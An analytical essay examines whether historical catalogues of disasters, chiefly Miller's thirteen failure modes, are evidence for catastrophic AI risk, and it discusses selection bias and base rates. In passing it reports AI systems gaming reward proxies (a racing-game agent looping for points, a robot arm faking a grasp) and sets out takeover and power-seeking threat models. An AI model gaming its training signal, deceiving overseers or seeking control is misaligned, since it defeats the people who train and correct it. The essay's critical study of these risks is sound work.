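# Historical precedents as evidence about catastrophic AI risk: how a cross-domain catalogue works and where it fails

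## What a catalogue of precedents is meant to show about AI

A catalogue of precedents lists past cases from many fields to show that a feared kind of failure has happened before. In the debate about advanced AI, the feared failures are those of an artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The cases come from conquest, finance, industry, biology and politics. The fullest catalogue to date is James D. Miller's essay "Precedents for the Unprecedented" (December 2025), which pairs thirteen kinds of failure with about a hundred cases.

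Writers on catastrophic AI risk turn to history because they lack the usual evidence. An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve will stick from records of past failures, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no records of how one fails. Researchers can watch today's AI systems misbehave, but those systems are weaker than a superintelligence, and its greater ability is the source of the worry. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes the literature on catastrophic AI risk as mostly qualitative and short of empirical precedent. A sceptic can therefore call the fear a fantasy without having to explain away any real event. A catalogue of real disasters makes that harder, because the sceptic then has to explain why what happened to an empire or a bank could not happen again with AI in the stronger position.

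The main alternative to cataloguing precedents is to invent scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of the most advanced AI systems, recommends "speculative pathology", the systematic writing of stories about possible failures and the harms they would bring. It offers this as a remedy for the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. Scenarios can cover events that have no parallel, but readers have only the author's reasoning by which to judge them. Precedents actually happened, but none involved a superintelligence, and the harm they caused is not an upper limit on the harm AI could cause.

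### The basic terms

Suppose a couple wants a new kitchen in a ninety-year-old house. When their neighbour put one in last year, her builder opened the wall and found rotten pipes, and the bill rose by half. The neighbour's kitchen is the *source case*, the past event from which the analogy starts. The couple's kitchen is the *target*, the thing they want to learn about. The *failure mode* is what went wrong, described generally enough to fit both kitchens. Here, a hidden defect is found after work has begun, when stopping costs more than paying for the repair.

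To put a number on their risk, the couple need to look beyond the neighbour's case to a *reference class*, a set of past events comparable to their own, such as all kitchen renovations in old houses in their town. The share of those renovations that ran over budget is the *base rate*. If twelve out of forty did, the base rate is 30 percent. The twenty-eight that came in on budget matter as much to that figure as the twelve, though people rarely talk about them. Some of the twenty-eight may have had old pipes behind the wall and still finished without trouble. These are *negative cases*, in which the conditions for the failure were present but the failure did not follow.

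In an analogy to AI, the catalogue's precedents are the source cases and a superintelligence is the target. The reference class is hard to choose because people who disagree about the risk also disagree about which past events a superintelligence should be grouped with.

### Illustrating, arguing and estimating

A past case can illustrate an idea, support an argument or help to estimate a frequency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, which show how these uses differ. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors coined "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by adapting the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which each side holds back because it expects ruinous retaliation. The old idea helps readers understand the new one, and would do so even if the Cold War had ended differently.

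The philosopher Toby Ord relies more heavily on the history, because his argument depends on specific events having happened. He points to security breaches in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, to warn against putting off AI safety work on the assumption that developers can keep their secrets. The review also cites Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) on the "n=1 problem", which is that nuclear weapons have arrived only once and a frequency can't be estimated from a single case.

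Past cases can also be used to argue that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and gives the example of a new diagnostic tool. The tool has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and only the interface differs, so its developer infers that it is safe too. The paper adds that such analogies weaken as the systems' architectures or contexts diverge. The developer can list and inspect the differences between the two tools. Nobody can do that for a sixteenth-century army and a future AI system, so the argument from conquest to superintelligence is much looser than the argument from one diagnostic tool to another.

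People can easily shift from one use of a catalogue to another without noticing, mistaking a vivid illustration for evidence or a long list of arguments for a count of cases.

### Possible, recurrent or likely

Three claims of very different strength can rest on the same list of cases.

The *possibility claim* is that a failure mode can happen at all. One sound case is enough to establish it. A case is sound if the event took place and the mechanism the writer names caused it. Further cases only guard against a mistake about the first. The claim is modest, but it refutes the view that the failure mode cannot happen. Applying it to AI requires an extra premise, that nothing about AI blocks the mechanism.

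The *recurrence claim* is that the same failure mode appears in different fields through the same mechanism. It needs several cases that arose separately and a description of the mechanism narrow enough to exclude some disasters. "Someone trusted what they should not have trusted" is too broad, because it fits a great many disasters and explains very little about them. A catalogue is most useful for showing recurrence, provided the description is narrow enough. If the same mechanism turns up among colonial officials, schoolteachers and milk suppliers, it probably does not depend on anything specific to one of those fields, and that is some reason to expect it in a new setting.

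The *likelihood claim* is that the failure mode is likely to occur in advanced AI at catastrophic scale. Supporting it requires a base rate, or some substitute for one, from a reference class in which AI plausibly belongs. That means including cases where the failure could have happened but didn't, as well as the disasters. A list of a hundred plane crashes doesn't show how dangerous flying is, because it leaves out the number of flights. The claim also requires separate evidence about scale, since a failure can be common but small.

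### Melamine in milk

On 9 September 2008 the *Shanghai Daily* reported that 14 infants in Gansu Province had developed kidney stones after drinking one brand of powdered formula. Investigators traced the illness to melamine, an industrial chemical used in resins, laminates and glues. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) explains that people at milk-collecting stations had added melamine to diluted raw milk to make it appear richer in protein.

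The trick worked because the usual tests measure nitrogen, and the laboratory infers the amount of protein from it. Protein is roughly 16 percent nitrogen, so laboratories conventionally multiply the nitrogen reading by 6.25. Melamine is 67 percent nitrogen by mass, according to *Emerging risks Melamine* (2018), a case study from the International Risk Governance Council. A gram of melamine therefore reads as a little over four grams of protein (0.67 × 6.25 ≈ 4.2). The Kjeldahl and Dumas methods, two conventional ways of determining protein, still cannot tell protein nitrogen from any other kind, as *FTIR Spectroscopy Coupled with Principal Component Analysis for Rapid Screening of Melamine* points out.

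By 1 December 2008, China's Ministry of Health had counted 294,000 affected children among 22.4 million screened. Hospitals had admitted 51,900 of the affected children, and six had died.

The milk case is enough to support the possibility claim, because it is a counterexample to the view that paying people by a sensible proxy is always safe. A measurable stand-in, or *proxy*, took the place of what buyers wanted. Someone found it cheaper to raise the proxy than to supply the real thing, and the readings stayed reassuring while the milk got worse.

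The melamine case counts as one entry when the catalogue is used to show that a pattern recurs. Melamine had already caused kidney failure in pets, in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, and in the American case someone had deliberately added it to a pet-food ingredient. But these outbreaks share a chemical and probably a motive, so together they are close to a single piece of evidence about proxies in general. A case from another trade, with a different measure, would add more evidence.

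The melamine case is unusual in having a base rate. FoodBev Media's *China's melamine contamination spreads* (2008) reported that tests found the chemical in batches at 22 of China's 109 milk powder manufacturers, or about one in five. That figure counts the 87 companies where the tests found nothing, and it is a good estimate for Chinese milk powder makers in September 2008. Nobody has the corresponding count for all the goods that buyers grade by a proxy. The rate also does not bear on how often an AI system will exploit a flaw in the score that its developers train it on, let alone on whether the result would be a global catastrophe. The contamination was a public health disaster, with six deaths and some 300,000 sick children, but it was many orders of magnitude smaller than the event that the likelihood claim is about.

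### An earlier pairing of AI risks with old accidents

Others had compared AI risks with past disasters before Miller. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a wide audience, sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue" AIs that escape control. Its chapter on organisations draws on the Challenger shuttle explosion, Chernobyl, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the 1979 leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

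They chose these accidents because, on their account, none of the organisations was under much competitive pressure at the time, so ending the race between AI developers would not by itself end accidents. They also argue that accidents still happen with nuclear reactors, even though reactors rest on well-understood theory and engineers test the components to extremes. AI has no comparable theory, so its developers have less reason for confidence. The argument has some force, but it concerns how well people understand a technology and doesn't establish how often accidents occur or how large they get.

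For *proxy gaming*, their name for the failure mode in the milk scandal, Hendrycks and his co-authors give recorded AI cases as well as human ones. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. Pupils learn to pass standardised tests without learning the material. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly, and it scored more that way than it could have by following the course, without ever finishing the race. The boat case shows directly that AI systems can game proxies, so the claim doesn't depend on an analogy with people. On deception, the paper likewise pairs Volkswagen's engine software, which cut emissions only under test conditions, with a robot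 arm that learned in training to place its hand between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly careful about what the precedents establish. Their stated question is "what could go wrong?", and they say that some of their catastrophes are likelier than others and that some rule each other out. They also discuss organisations that run reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control and avoid catastrophe. These are negative cases, though they don't call them that.

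### The steps from a past case to a warning

Arguing from events like these to a warning about superintelligence requires five steps, taken in order. The possibility claim depends mainly on describing a case correctly and matching it to AI. The recurrence claim also depends on adding up the cases, and the likelihood claim depends on all five steps. The melamine case can illustrate each step.

1. Choose the cases. Melamine suggests itself because children fell ill. Tests that sellers never learned to cheat do not suggest themselves, and a search for disasters will not turn them up.

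2. Describe them. A paragraph has to leave nearly everything out, and what stays in decides which failure mode the case exemplifies. Gossner and colleagues attribute the unexpected size of the incident to several factors, among them the deliberate adulteration, the age of the victims, the global distribution of the products and the delay in reporting. Companies were apparently receiving complaints about sick babies as early as December 2007, nine months before the public heard. With that detail at the front, a story about a bad proxy becomes a story about concealment.

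3. Match them to AI. The supplier corresponds to the AI system, the nitrogen reading to the score that training rewards, and the protein to what the developers actually want. The fit is close on incentives and poor on knowledge: the people who added melamine knew they were deceiving the buyer, while the boat program had only its score to go by. If proxy gaming requires no intent, that difference is harmless. For a warning about AI systems that deceive on purpose it would matter a good deal.

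4. Add them up. Milk, rat tails, school tests and the boat support the recurrence claim better together than any of them does alone, provided that the same mechanism is at work in each and that the writer has not counted one event several times.

5. Project to catastrophe. Here the writer moves from harms of a size that history contains to a harm of a size that it does not. In 2008 the fraud came to light, Chinese authorities announced the recall of about 9,000 tons of milk powder, and 68 countries banned or recalled suspect foods. The people who had trusted the readings were still in charge, and they could act once they knew. A catastrophe of the kind Miller has in mind requires that this sort of correction fail, either because the AI system prevents it or because the damage outruns it. The melamine case gives no evidence that it would, so that evidence has to come from somewhere else.

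## Miller's catalogue of thirteen failure modes

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) is the fullest catalogue. It sorts 104 entries under thirteen failure modes. Most entries are a single paragraph, including the one on the melamine scandal. The essay came out in the journal *SuperIntelligence* in December 2025, and Miller posted it on 16 January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

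Miller's stated aim is to show sceptics that worries about superintelligence "track recurring failure modes in our world". This is a fairly modest claim about recurrence.

### The author, the AI help and the readers

Miller has long argued one side of this subject. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, a personal statement for Aporia Magazine, he calls himself a "doomer", slang for someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster. In his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, he imagined a person arguing for their life with an AI that wants to kill them. In a later post, he argues that warnings of extinction have failed to slow the race to superintelligence and that the prospect of suffering may move powerful people more. The catalogue has a chapter on suffering. An advocate can collect sound cases, but he probably won't have searched as hard for cases that weaken his argument.

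Miller wrote the essay with "extensive assistance" from AI and says he could not have produced it otherwise. The collaboration was part of his effort to rebuild his intellectual life after a stroke. He also offers it as evidence that the subject is no longer speculative fiction, since a current system can help make the case that its successors may be catastrophic. The collaboration does show that AI can write fluently about colonial history and bond ratings, but this has no bearing on whether the fall of the Aztecs is a good guide to what a superintelligence would do.

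The journal's *Submissions* page limits unmodified AI text to 30 percent of an article. Authors must read every word, check that each source exists and is accurate, and disclose which model they used for which task. The editors call the policy "fluid", so Miller may have worked under different rules. The LessWrong version does not name a model or mark the passages that AI drafted.

Language models sometimes state false facts confidently, which would matter less if readers could trace the history to its sources. But only two of the 104 entries cite any. One is about the 2010 "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and partly recovered within minutes, and the other is about leaders who take psychoactive drugs. These two entries cite three of the fifteen works in the reference list, and the other twelve support Miller's general descriptions of the failure modes.

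Readers on LessWrong liked *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. It appears in an audio feed for posts that the forum has curated or that have at least 125 karma, the forum's voting score. On a list of twenty posts that Miller made between 2016 and 2024, the highest score is 45, and a short piece from January 2024 on Cortés and AI risk has 14. One commenter planned to use the new essay as a standard answer to people who ask how an AI could take over, because it gives so many examples of takeovers by mere humans. In the discussion, Miller agreed that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

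### The thirteen modes

Miller gives each failure mode a chapter, in which he states the danger in general terms, explains the mechanism and then goes through the entries. Most entries end with a sentence or two about AI. The table keeps his order but uses shorter names. He uses *optimiser* to mean anything that pushes the world toward a goal or a higher score, whether or not it has a mind.

| Failure mode | Mechanism | Entries | A typical entry |
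|---|---|---|---|
| Power asymmetry | A more capable agent takes over the institutions that others depend on, and they cannot take them back | 14 | Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa |
| Instrumental power-seeking | Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so agents with different goals all seek power | 4 | Revolutionaries of every creed seizing the police, the press and the courts |
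| Hired power turning inward | An employer gives key positions to a force stronger than its own guards, without ever binding that force's interests to its own | 10 | Egypt's Mamluk slave soldiers, who replaced the dynasty that had bought them |
| Proxy optimisation | An optimiser raises the measured stand-in, and the thing people wanted gets worse | 12 | Soviet factories that met a quota in tons with a few huge, useless nails |
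| Speed | Linked automatic systems fail faster than people can understand or stop them | 7 | Knight Capital's trading software, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes |
| Rewriting of values | A system changes what its hosts want, so that they serve it willingly | 11 | A fungus that makes infected ants climb to a good place for its spores |
| Competitive races | Rivals who cut corners gain ground, and cautious ones must follow or lose | 5 | Doping in sport |
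| Suffering | An industry or a state turns suffering into profit or power and becomes very hard to dismantle | 6 | Rubber quotas in the Congo Free State |
| Externalities | Those who profit from an activity pass its costs to people with no say in it | 6 | Leaded petrol |
| Knowing collective gambles | Leaders take a course that they expect may end in disaster, because backing down seems worse | 7 | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor |
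| Selection for deception | Inspection removes the cheats who get caught and leaves the ones who hide well | 8 | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| Entrenchment | People keep an unsafe system running because stopping it would cost too much | 8 | Banks that governments dare not let fail |
| Value drift | Changes in staff, incentives and surroundings carry a creation away from its founders' purpose | 6 | Harvard, founded to train Puritan ministers |

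The total of 104 is a count of paragraphs, and a paragraph can cover several events. One covers Napoleon, Deng Xiaoping, Lee Kuan Yew, Genghis Khan, Julius Caesar and Alexander the Great. Another covers four royal heirs who undid a parent's work. Four subjects also appear under two modes each. Cancer illustrates both power-seeking and deception, while factory farming and plantation slavery each illustrate both competitive races and suffering. Launch-on-warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, appears under both speed and collective gambles. Miller points out the repetition only for factory farming. Without the repeats, there are 100 separate subjects, but that number doesn't measure how much independent evidence they provide.

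The subjects range widely. The oldest is the Great Oxygenation Event, in which bacteria that had evolved a new kind of photosynthesis filled the environment with oxygen and poisoned most of the life around them. Miller calls it an extinction-level precedent. A dozen entries are about cells, parasites and similar biology. Only four concern products of machine learning: the ranking systems of social media, targeted advertising, Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and the chatbot model GPT-4o. The number of entries for a mode is also unrelated to the strength of the claim made about it. Instrumental power-seeking has the fewest entries, although it comes with the boldest claim in the essay, that almost any capable agent will try to gain control of its environment whatever its goal.

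In nine of the modes, the AI system itself is the main danger. In the other four (competitive races, externalities, collective gambles and entrenchment), the people who build and run it are mostly responsible for the failure. Those four contain 26 entries, a quarter of the total. Their comparisons with AI are easier to accept because the historical case and the AI case both involve firms and governments under pressure. For example, a laboratory that cuts corners to keep up with a rival is in much the same position as a cyclist who dopes to keep up with the field.

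Miller introduces externalities as a problem of laboratories that profit from AI while everyone else carries the risk, and his entries on fossil fuels and antibiotics fit that description. But in the next four entries (lead, microplastics, space debris and the oxygen catastrophe), the polluter corresponds to the AI system rather than the people building it. Whether laboratories offload risk is a separate question from whether an AI system would poison its surroundings, and a case that bears on one may be useless for the other.

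### The Praetorian Guard

Miller opens his chapter on hired power by arguing that a ruler who hands fighting or tax collection to a force stronger than his own guards has created an armed faction, and that only fragile incentives and a short contract keep it obedient. Once that force occupies the forts and the treasury, he says, the ruler is worse off than if he had never hired it. His first example is the Praetorian Guard.

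Augustus, the first Roman emperor, created the Praetorian Guard as an elite household force and stationed it near Rome. Its men were paid unusually well, had direct access to the emperor and controlled the approaches to his palace. Over time its officers learned that no emperor could rule without them. They took part in assassinations and imposed Claudius on a surprised Senate. They murdered Pertinax when he tried to discipline them, and they auctioned the throne to Didius Julianus. By then, on Miller's account, the Guard had changed from the dynasty's protectors into an armed interest group that could extort money, block reforms and decide the succession behind a façade of Roman law.

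None of the ten entries on hired power mentions AI, so the comparison depends on the chapter's opening, where Miller warns that people may hire AI systems "as if they were loyal contractors". Readers have to infer the rest. The emperor is presumably the company or government that runs the system, and the approaches to the palace are its networks and accounts. The guardsmen were dangerous because of where they were posted and didn't have to be cleverer than the emperor, so the case supports the claim that AI systems well short of superintelligence could be dangerous too. However, the guardsmen sold the throne and left the office of emperor in place, perhaps because they needed somebody to pay them, and the case doesn't show whether an AI system would need people at all.

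Miller's next entry is about choosing more loyal guards. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam, raised them in barracks and made them their personal slaves, with no hereditary titles and no ties to provincial elites. For generations these soldiers, the Janissaries, were a disciplined infantry that owed everything to the court. Then they settled in Istanbul, grew rich and began to act collectively. They killed the reforming sultan Osman II and blocked Selim III's attempt to modernise the army. Miller attributes this to the safeguards, which had concentrated the soldiers' dependence on their own corps. The warning for AI would be that a system can behave loyally for a long time under one set of conditions and stop when they change.

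The oddest entry in the chapter is about Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1802 to put down a slave revolt. He had let them hope for an independent Poland. Some deserted or joined the rebels, and the new Haitian state gave them land and citizenship. The case fits the failure mode because a hired force turned against its employer. But most readers will be glad that it did, and a developer could reasonably conclude that some disobedience is worth keeping.

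### The credit rating agencies before 2008

Rating agencies grade a bond by how safe it is for the lender. Miller writes that from roughly 2002 to 2007 they gave very high grades to securities whose income came from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Issuers pooled the loans and cut each pool into slices, or *tranches*. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top one lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted.

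The safety of the top slice therefore depended on how correlated defaults were. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 30 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is below one in 100 million, but if all the borrowers default together or not at all, it is one in ten. Miller explains that the agencies' models underestimated this correlation for a nationwide fall in house prices. Issuers learned which features raised a pool's rating in the models and assembled their pools to match, so even risky loans from the peak of the boom in 2005 and 2006 could get top ratings.

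Banks, investors and the regulators who set banks' capital requirements treated credit ratings as accurate measures of safety. This encouraged more borrowing and left much of the financial system exposed to the same loans. House prices began to fall in 2006, missed payments on subprime loans jumped in 2007, and in 2008 major institutions failed or needed rescue. Miller says a powerful AI system can act in "exactly" this way, by optimising a flawed metric, building up hidden risk and then setting off a sudden failure.

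Each bad batch of milk harmed the children who drank it, whereas the damage from the ratings built up unnoticed while the grades looked fine, then hit everyone at about the same time. That is closer to the catastrophe Miller has in mind. "Exactly" is too strong, however, because issuers gamed the ratings and the models behind the ratings were also mistaken about housing. Even without the gaming, that mistake would still have made many top-rated securities riskier than they looked. Only the gaming is an instance of proxy optimisation, and the entry doesn't show how much of the crisis the gaming explains.

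### The Border Gateway Protocol

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) directs traffic between the separate networks that make up the internet. Each network's operators announce which addresses it can reach, neighbouring networks pass the announcements on, and data follows the resulting routes. According to Miller, BGP's designers assumed in 1989 that they could trust the participants and built in no security. A single false announcement, whether careless or malicious, can divert or block the traffic of a whole country or a large company, and this has happened many times.

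BGP's weakness is well known, but nobody can switch it off and install something better, because the shutdown would halt global traffic and cause an immediate economic crisis. Engineers add partial fixes and hope they hold. Miller thinks an AI system that handled communication and authentication (checking who is who) could end up in the same position. He describes entrenchment as a functional equivalent of a failure of *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction or shutdown from the people in charge. An entrenched system stays on because its operators judge that turning it off would be worse, not because it resists them.

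This comparison is one of the most convincing in the catalogue because it assumes little about AI. People only have to come to depend on a system before they have dealt with its faults, and the system needs no plan or unusual intelligence. Miller gives a small example from AI in the same chapter. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a newer model, users who had grown attached to the old one or built their work around it protested until the company brought it back.

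The entry is much weaker evidence about harm. BGP has had its known flaw for more than 35 years, and the internet still works. Outages and hijacked routes do real harm, but partial fixes have prevented a general collapse. The case is good evidence that people will keep a flawed system running, but it gives no reason to think that doing so ends in catastrophe.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Miller gives no rule for choosing cases. He doesn't explain where he looked, what would have excluded a case or how many he rejected. No chapter covers negative cases, such as mercenaries who served out their contracts and went home. He also doesn't put a number on any of the risks. In the entry on processed food, he tells readers to assign "a high probability" to AI systems finding new stimuli that activate human reward systems more strongly than any drug, but he doesn't derive this judgement from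 the food case.

Some of Miller's entries contain evidence against the opening chapter's statement that a stronger arrival builds a system that the weaker party "cannot undo". A large coalition removed Napoleon, senators killed Caesar, and Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the whole Janissary corps in 1826. In 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had built up, seized a military headquarters and sent armoured columns toward Moscow. Miller's entry does not mention that the columns turned back before reaching the city. The chapter on suffering is about arrangements that are extremely hard to dismantle, but four of its six entries describe ones that no longer exist: the Congo Free State, the Caribbean slave plantations, the Gulag and the Nazi camps.

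Miller takes the defeats of conquerors as evidence of how hard resistance is. He writes that stopping them took "extreme and coordinated effort" and that a superintelligence would be harder to stop than any of them. He could add that Napoleon fell to states he did not control, whereas a superintelligence that controlled everything would leave no one outside to form a coalition. That may be right, but it assumes that the AI system already has complete control. The historical cases suggest looking at an earlier stage, when someone outside its control is still strong enough to act.

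### From recurrence to "significant risk"

The essay's stated aim is to show recurrence, but its language is stronger. All thirteen chapters and the conclusion open with nearly the same assertion, that superintelligence poses a "significant risk of catastrophe", so readers see the claim about likelihood before any of the cases.

Miller argues in his conclusion that weaker groups have repeatedly let a more capable force inside their defences and trusted written rules or shared interests to restrain it. If present trends continue, he writes, AI will match or surpass the strengths of those forces, such as foresight and coordination. People are also giving AI systems more and more influence over infrastructure and information. The outcome could be permanently catastrophic if a superintelligence followed the same "geometry of advantage and dependence", even without repeating any past case exactly.

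Two of those premises concern how capable AI systems will become and how much control people will give them. They need evidence about AI, which conquests and mercenary revolts can't provide. The historical premise describes what happened to the losers. It would help show how likely such losses are only alongside a count of the weaker parties that hired or hosted a stronger force and came to no harm. The premise also fits only part of the catalogue. The 24 entries on power asymmetry and hired power mostly match it well, but overfishing doesn't, because no stronger party came in from outside and the fishing fleets ruined their own stocks.

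Miller ends by saying the precedents should change what kinds of AI systems people build, how fast they build them and how much power they let those systems gather. He bases this demand on a "significant" risk but never says how large a risk he means. Even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe might be enough to justify the demand, and someone who accepted only the recurrence claim could still agree with it, but Miller doesn't make that argument.

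## How the cases are chosen and which cases are missing

Miller's one condition for including a case in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is that a pattern like the one feared from AI "has already caused serious harm". This excludes a hired army that fought, was paid and went home, even if its position closely resembled that of the Praetorian Guard. Social scientists call this *selecting on the outcome*, which means choosing cases because they ended in a particular way. It undermines some arguments but not others.

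Suppose a historian wants to know how dangerous it is to hire an army stronger than one's own guards. She searches for such armies that turned on their employers and finds ten. The betrayal rate is 50 percent if there were twenty such armies in history, but 0.5 percent if there were two thousand. Because she looked only for betrayals, she would find the same ten in either case, so she can't tell which rate is right, however thoroughly she describes them.

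Even with complete records, she would have to decide what to count. If a palace guard serves loyally for two hundred years and then murders the sultan, the betrayal rate is 100 percent per army but 0.5 percent per year of service. A ruler who needs soldiers for one campaign should care about the yearly rate, but one founding a permanent corps should care about the rate per army, as should anyone who expects to give AI systems lasting control over something important.

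The missing cases are easy to identify for some entries. Miller's chapter on power asymmetry includes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose board dismissed him in November 2023. More than ninety percent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. Miller calls this a small-scale preview of an AI system that nobody can remove even after insiders decide it is too risky. But boards often dismiss chief executives, who usually stay dismissed, and Altman's return became famous partly because it was unusual.

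### What happens when someone adds the other cases

The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested how much the choice of cases matters by taking well-known arguments and adding the cases they had left out. In her first example, scholars who wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. The governments of all five tightly controlled workers and unions, so many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible explanations, such as that a docile workforce attracts foreign investment.

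Geddes points out that studying only successes provides only half the information needed. Scholars who studied the fast-growing countries knew what those countries had in common, but they hadn't checked whether slow-growing countries had it too. To find out, Geddes took Taiwan and the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, leaving out communist states, rich oil exporters, countries with long civil wars and very small countries. She scored each country's treatment of labour from 1 (free unions and legal, fairly frequent strikes, as in India) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence against workers, as in Syria). Then she compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

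| Countries compared | Link between repression and growth | Share of the variation in growth that repression accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| The five well-known fast growers | None among the five | – |
| East Asia | More repression goes with faster growth | 56 percent |
| Developing countries in general | Very slightly negative | 7 percent |
| Those at least as advanced as South Korea | No straight-line link | 1 percent |

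The apparent link between labour repression and growth disappeared once Geddes included slow-growing countries in the sample, because they repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Her scores are rough, and she says the link might reappear if someone controlled for other influences on growth.

Specialists on East Asia chose their countries by location, but the effect was much the same as choosing them for fast growth. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Fame could distort a catalogue of precedents in the same way. A compiler could include every famous private army, loyal or not, and still end up with mostly treacherous ones if private armies become famous mainly through treachery.

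Geddes's second example is closer to Miller's kind of history. In *States and Social Revolutions*, the sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that they began with military pressure from abroad. In her account, this pressure pushes officials into reforms, the dominant class resists and the elite splits. If peasants live in villages that run their own affairs, they use this opportunity to rebel. Skocpol checked the later steps against some countries without revolutions, including Prussia and Japan, but she offered no such comparison for the first step, from foreign threat to crisis.

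To test that link, Geddes found nine Latin American countries that had the kind of landowners and villages Skocpol's theory requires. She looked for wars they lost that also brought invasion or loss of territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Of the eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution in that time, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat beforehand. Geddes does not claim to have refuted Skocpol, since the nine countries were not a random sample and losing a war is a crude measure of threat.

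Defeat may still have made revolution more likely. Between the mid-1820s and 1990, nine countries had a total of about seventy-four twenty-year periods. If roughly sixty-six of those did not follow a defeat, two revolutions among them is a rate of about 3 percent, compared with one in eight, or 12.5 percent, after a defeat. This is a rough calculation that Geddes doesn't make, and the difference would disappear without the single Bolivian case. But how often a condition leads to a bad outcome is a separate question from whether it makes that outcome more likely, and a list of disasters makes the two easy to confuse. For example, if only one hired army in fifty ever turned on its employer, that could still be several times the rate for armies that rulers raised from their own subjects. It could also be lower, since regular officers stage coups too.

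Missing cases weaken Miller's argument most where he makes a claim about frequency. He writes that revolutionary movements "almost always discover" that their most urgent task is to grab as much power as possible. His examples are the Bolsheviks, the Cuban and Iranian revolutionaries, the Jacobins and the Chinese Communists, all of whom ended up running a country. A movement that ignored the army and the police would probably have lost, so it wouldn't be on the list. The five cases fit the idea that seizing power helps a movement achieve its other aims, though checking even that would mean looking at movements that lost. They can't show how many movements seek power in the first place, and Miller needs that evidence to support his claim that almost any capable agent will try to control its environment.

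### When the bad endings are enough

Choosing cases by their outcomes doesn't weaken the possibility claim, which needs only one sound case. The Praetorian Guard sold the Roman throne, which shows that a ruler's own protectors can do this, however many guards elsewhere stayed loyal.

Cases chosen this way can also show how a failure unfolds. Geddes considers them ideal for working out the details of a process and for suggesting causes nobody had thought of. She objects to then using the same cases to test the theory they suggested.

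The book *Analytic Induction for Social Research* defends studying only positive cases. In analytic induction, a researcher collects instances of an outcome and looks for the conditions they share. The aim is to learn how the outcome happens, which is a separate question from how likely it is. The book also questions whether "negative" cases form a real group. For example, people who didn't vote Republican might have voted Democratic, forgotten to vote or spoiled their ballot on purpose, and each has its own explanation.

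Hired armies that never turned on their employers are probably just as mixed. Some took their money and left, some lost the war first, and some had an employer who saw the danger and disbanded them. The last group would be the most useful to anyone interested in controlling AI, because the employer did something that worked. The book suggests asking "What happened instead?" of every case that had the conditions but not the outcome. That would be a good question to ask about one case in Miller's own list, the Wagner Group's columns, which turned back on their way to Moscow.

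The book sorts cases into four groups, according to whether the suspected cause was present and whether the outcome occurred. For hired power, the groups would look like this.

| | No hired force stronger than the ruler's guards | A hired force stronger than the ruler's guards |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers turned on the ruler | Coups by the ruler's regular officers | Most of Miller's examples |
| Soldiers did not turn | Rulers whose own troops stayed obedient | Hired armies that served and left, or that someone disbanded in time |

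A historian needs the whole right-hand column to learn how often hiring such a force ends in betrayal, the whole top row to learn whether betrayals usually come from hired troops, and both columns to learn whether hiring adds to the danger. The book gives 85 percent as an example of the rate at which a researcher might call a condition "usually sufficient" for an outcome. With ten betrayals, a historian could reach that rate only if no more than one comparable army had stayed loyal. One loyal army would make the rate 91 percent, and two would lower it to 83 percent.

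Choosing a condition that already contains the outcome also empties the bottom right-hand cell, but it teaches us nothing. According to the book, analytic induction has tended to do this. Miller comes close to it when he describes the danger as giving systems control "while never fully binding their interests to ours". If the only evidence that the Janissaries' interests weren't fully bound to the Ottoman sultan's is that they later rebelled, then armies are classed as bound or unbound by whether they rebelled, and no case could count against the theory. A useful condition is one that somebody could have checked beforehand, such as who held the treasury or how many of the troops in the capital were hired.

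In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), David Collier and James Mahoney argue that researchers who study a few cases closely should worry about selection even if they don't want to generalise. One reason, which applies directly to a catalogue, is that the cause a writer names could be present in every case and have had no effect in any of them, as may have been true of labour repression in the five fast-growing countries.

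### Which uneventful cases count

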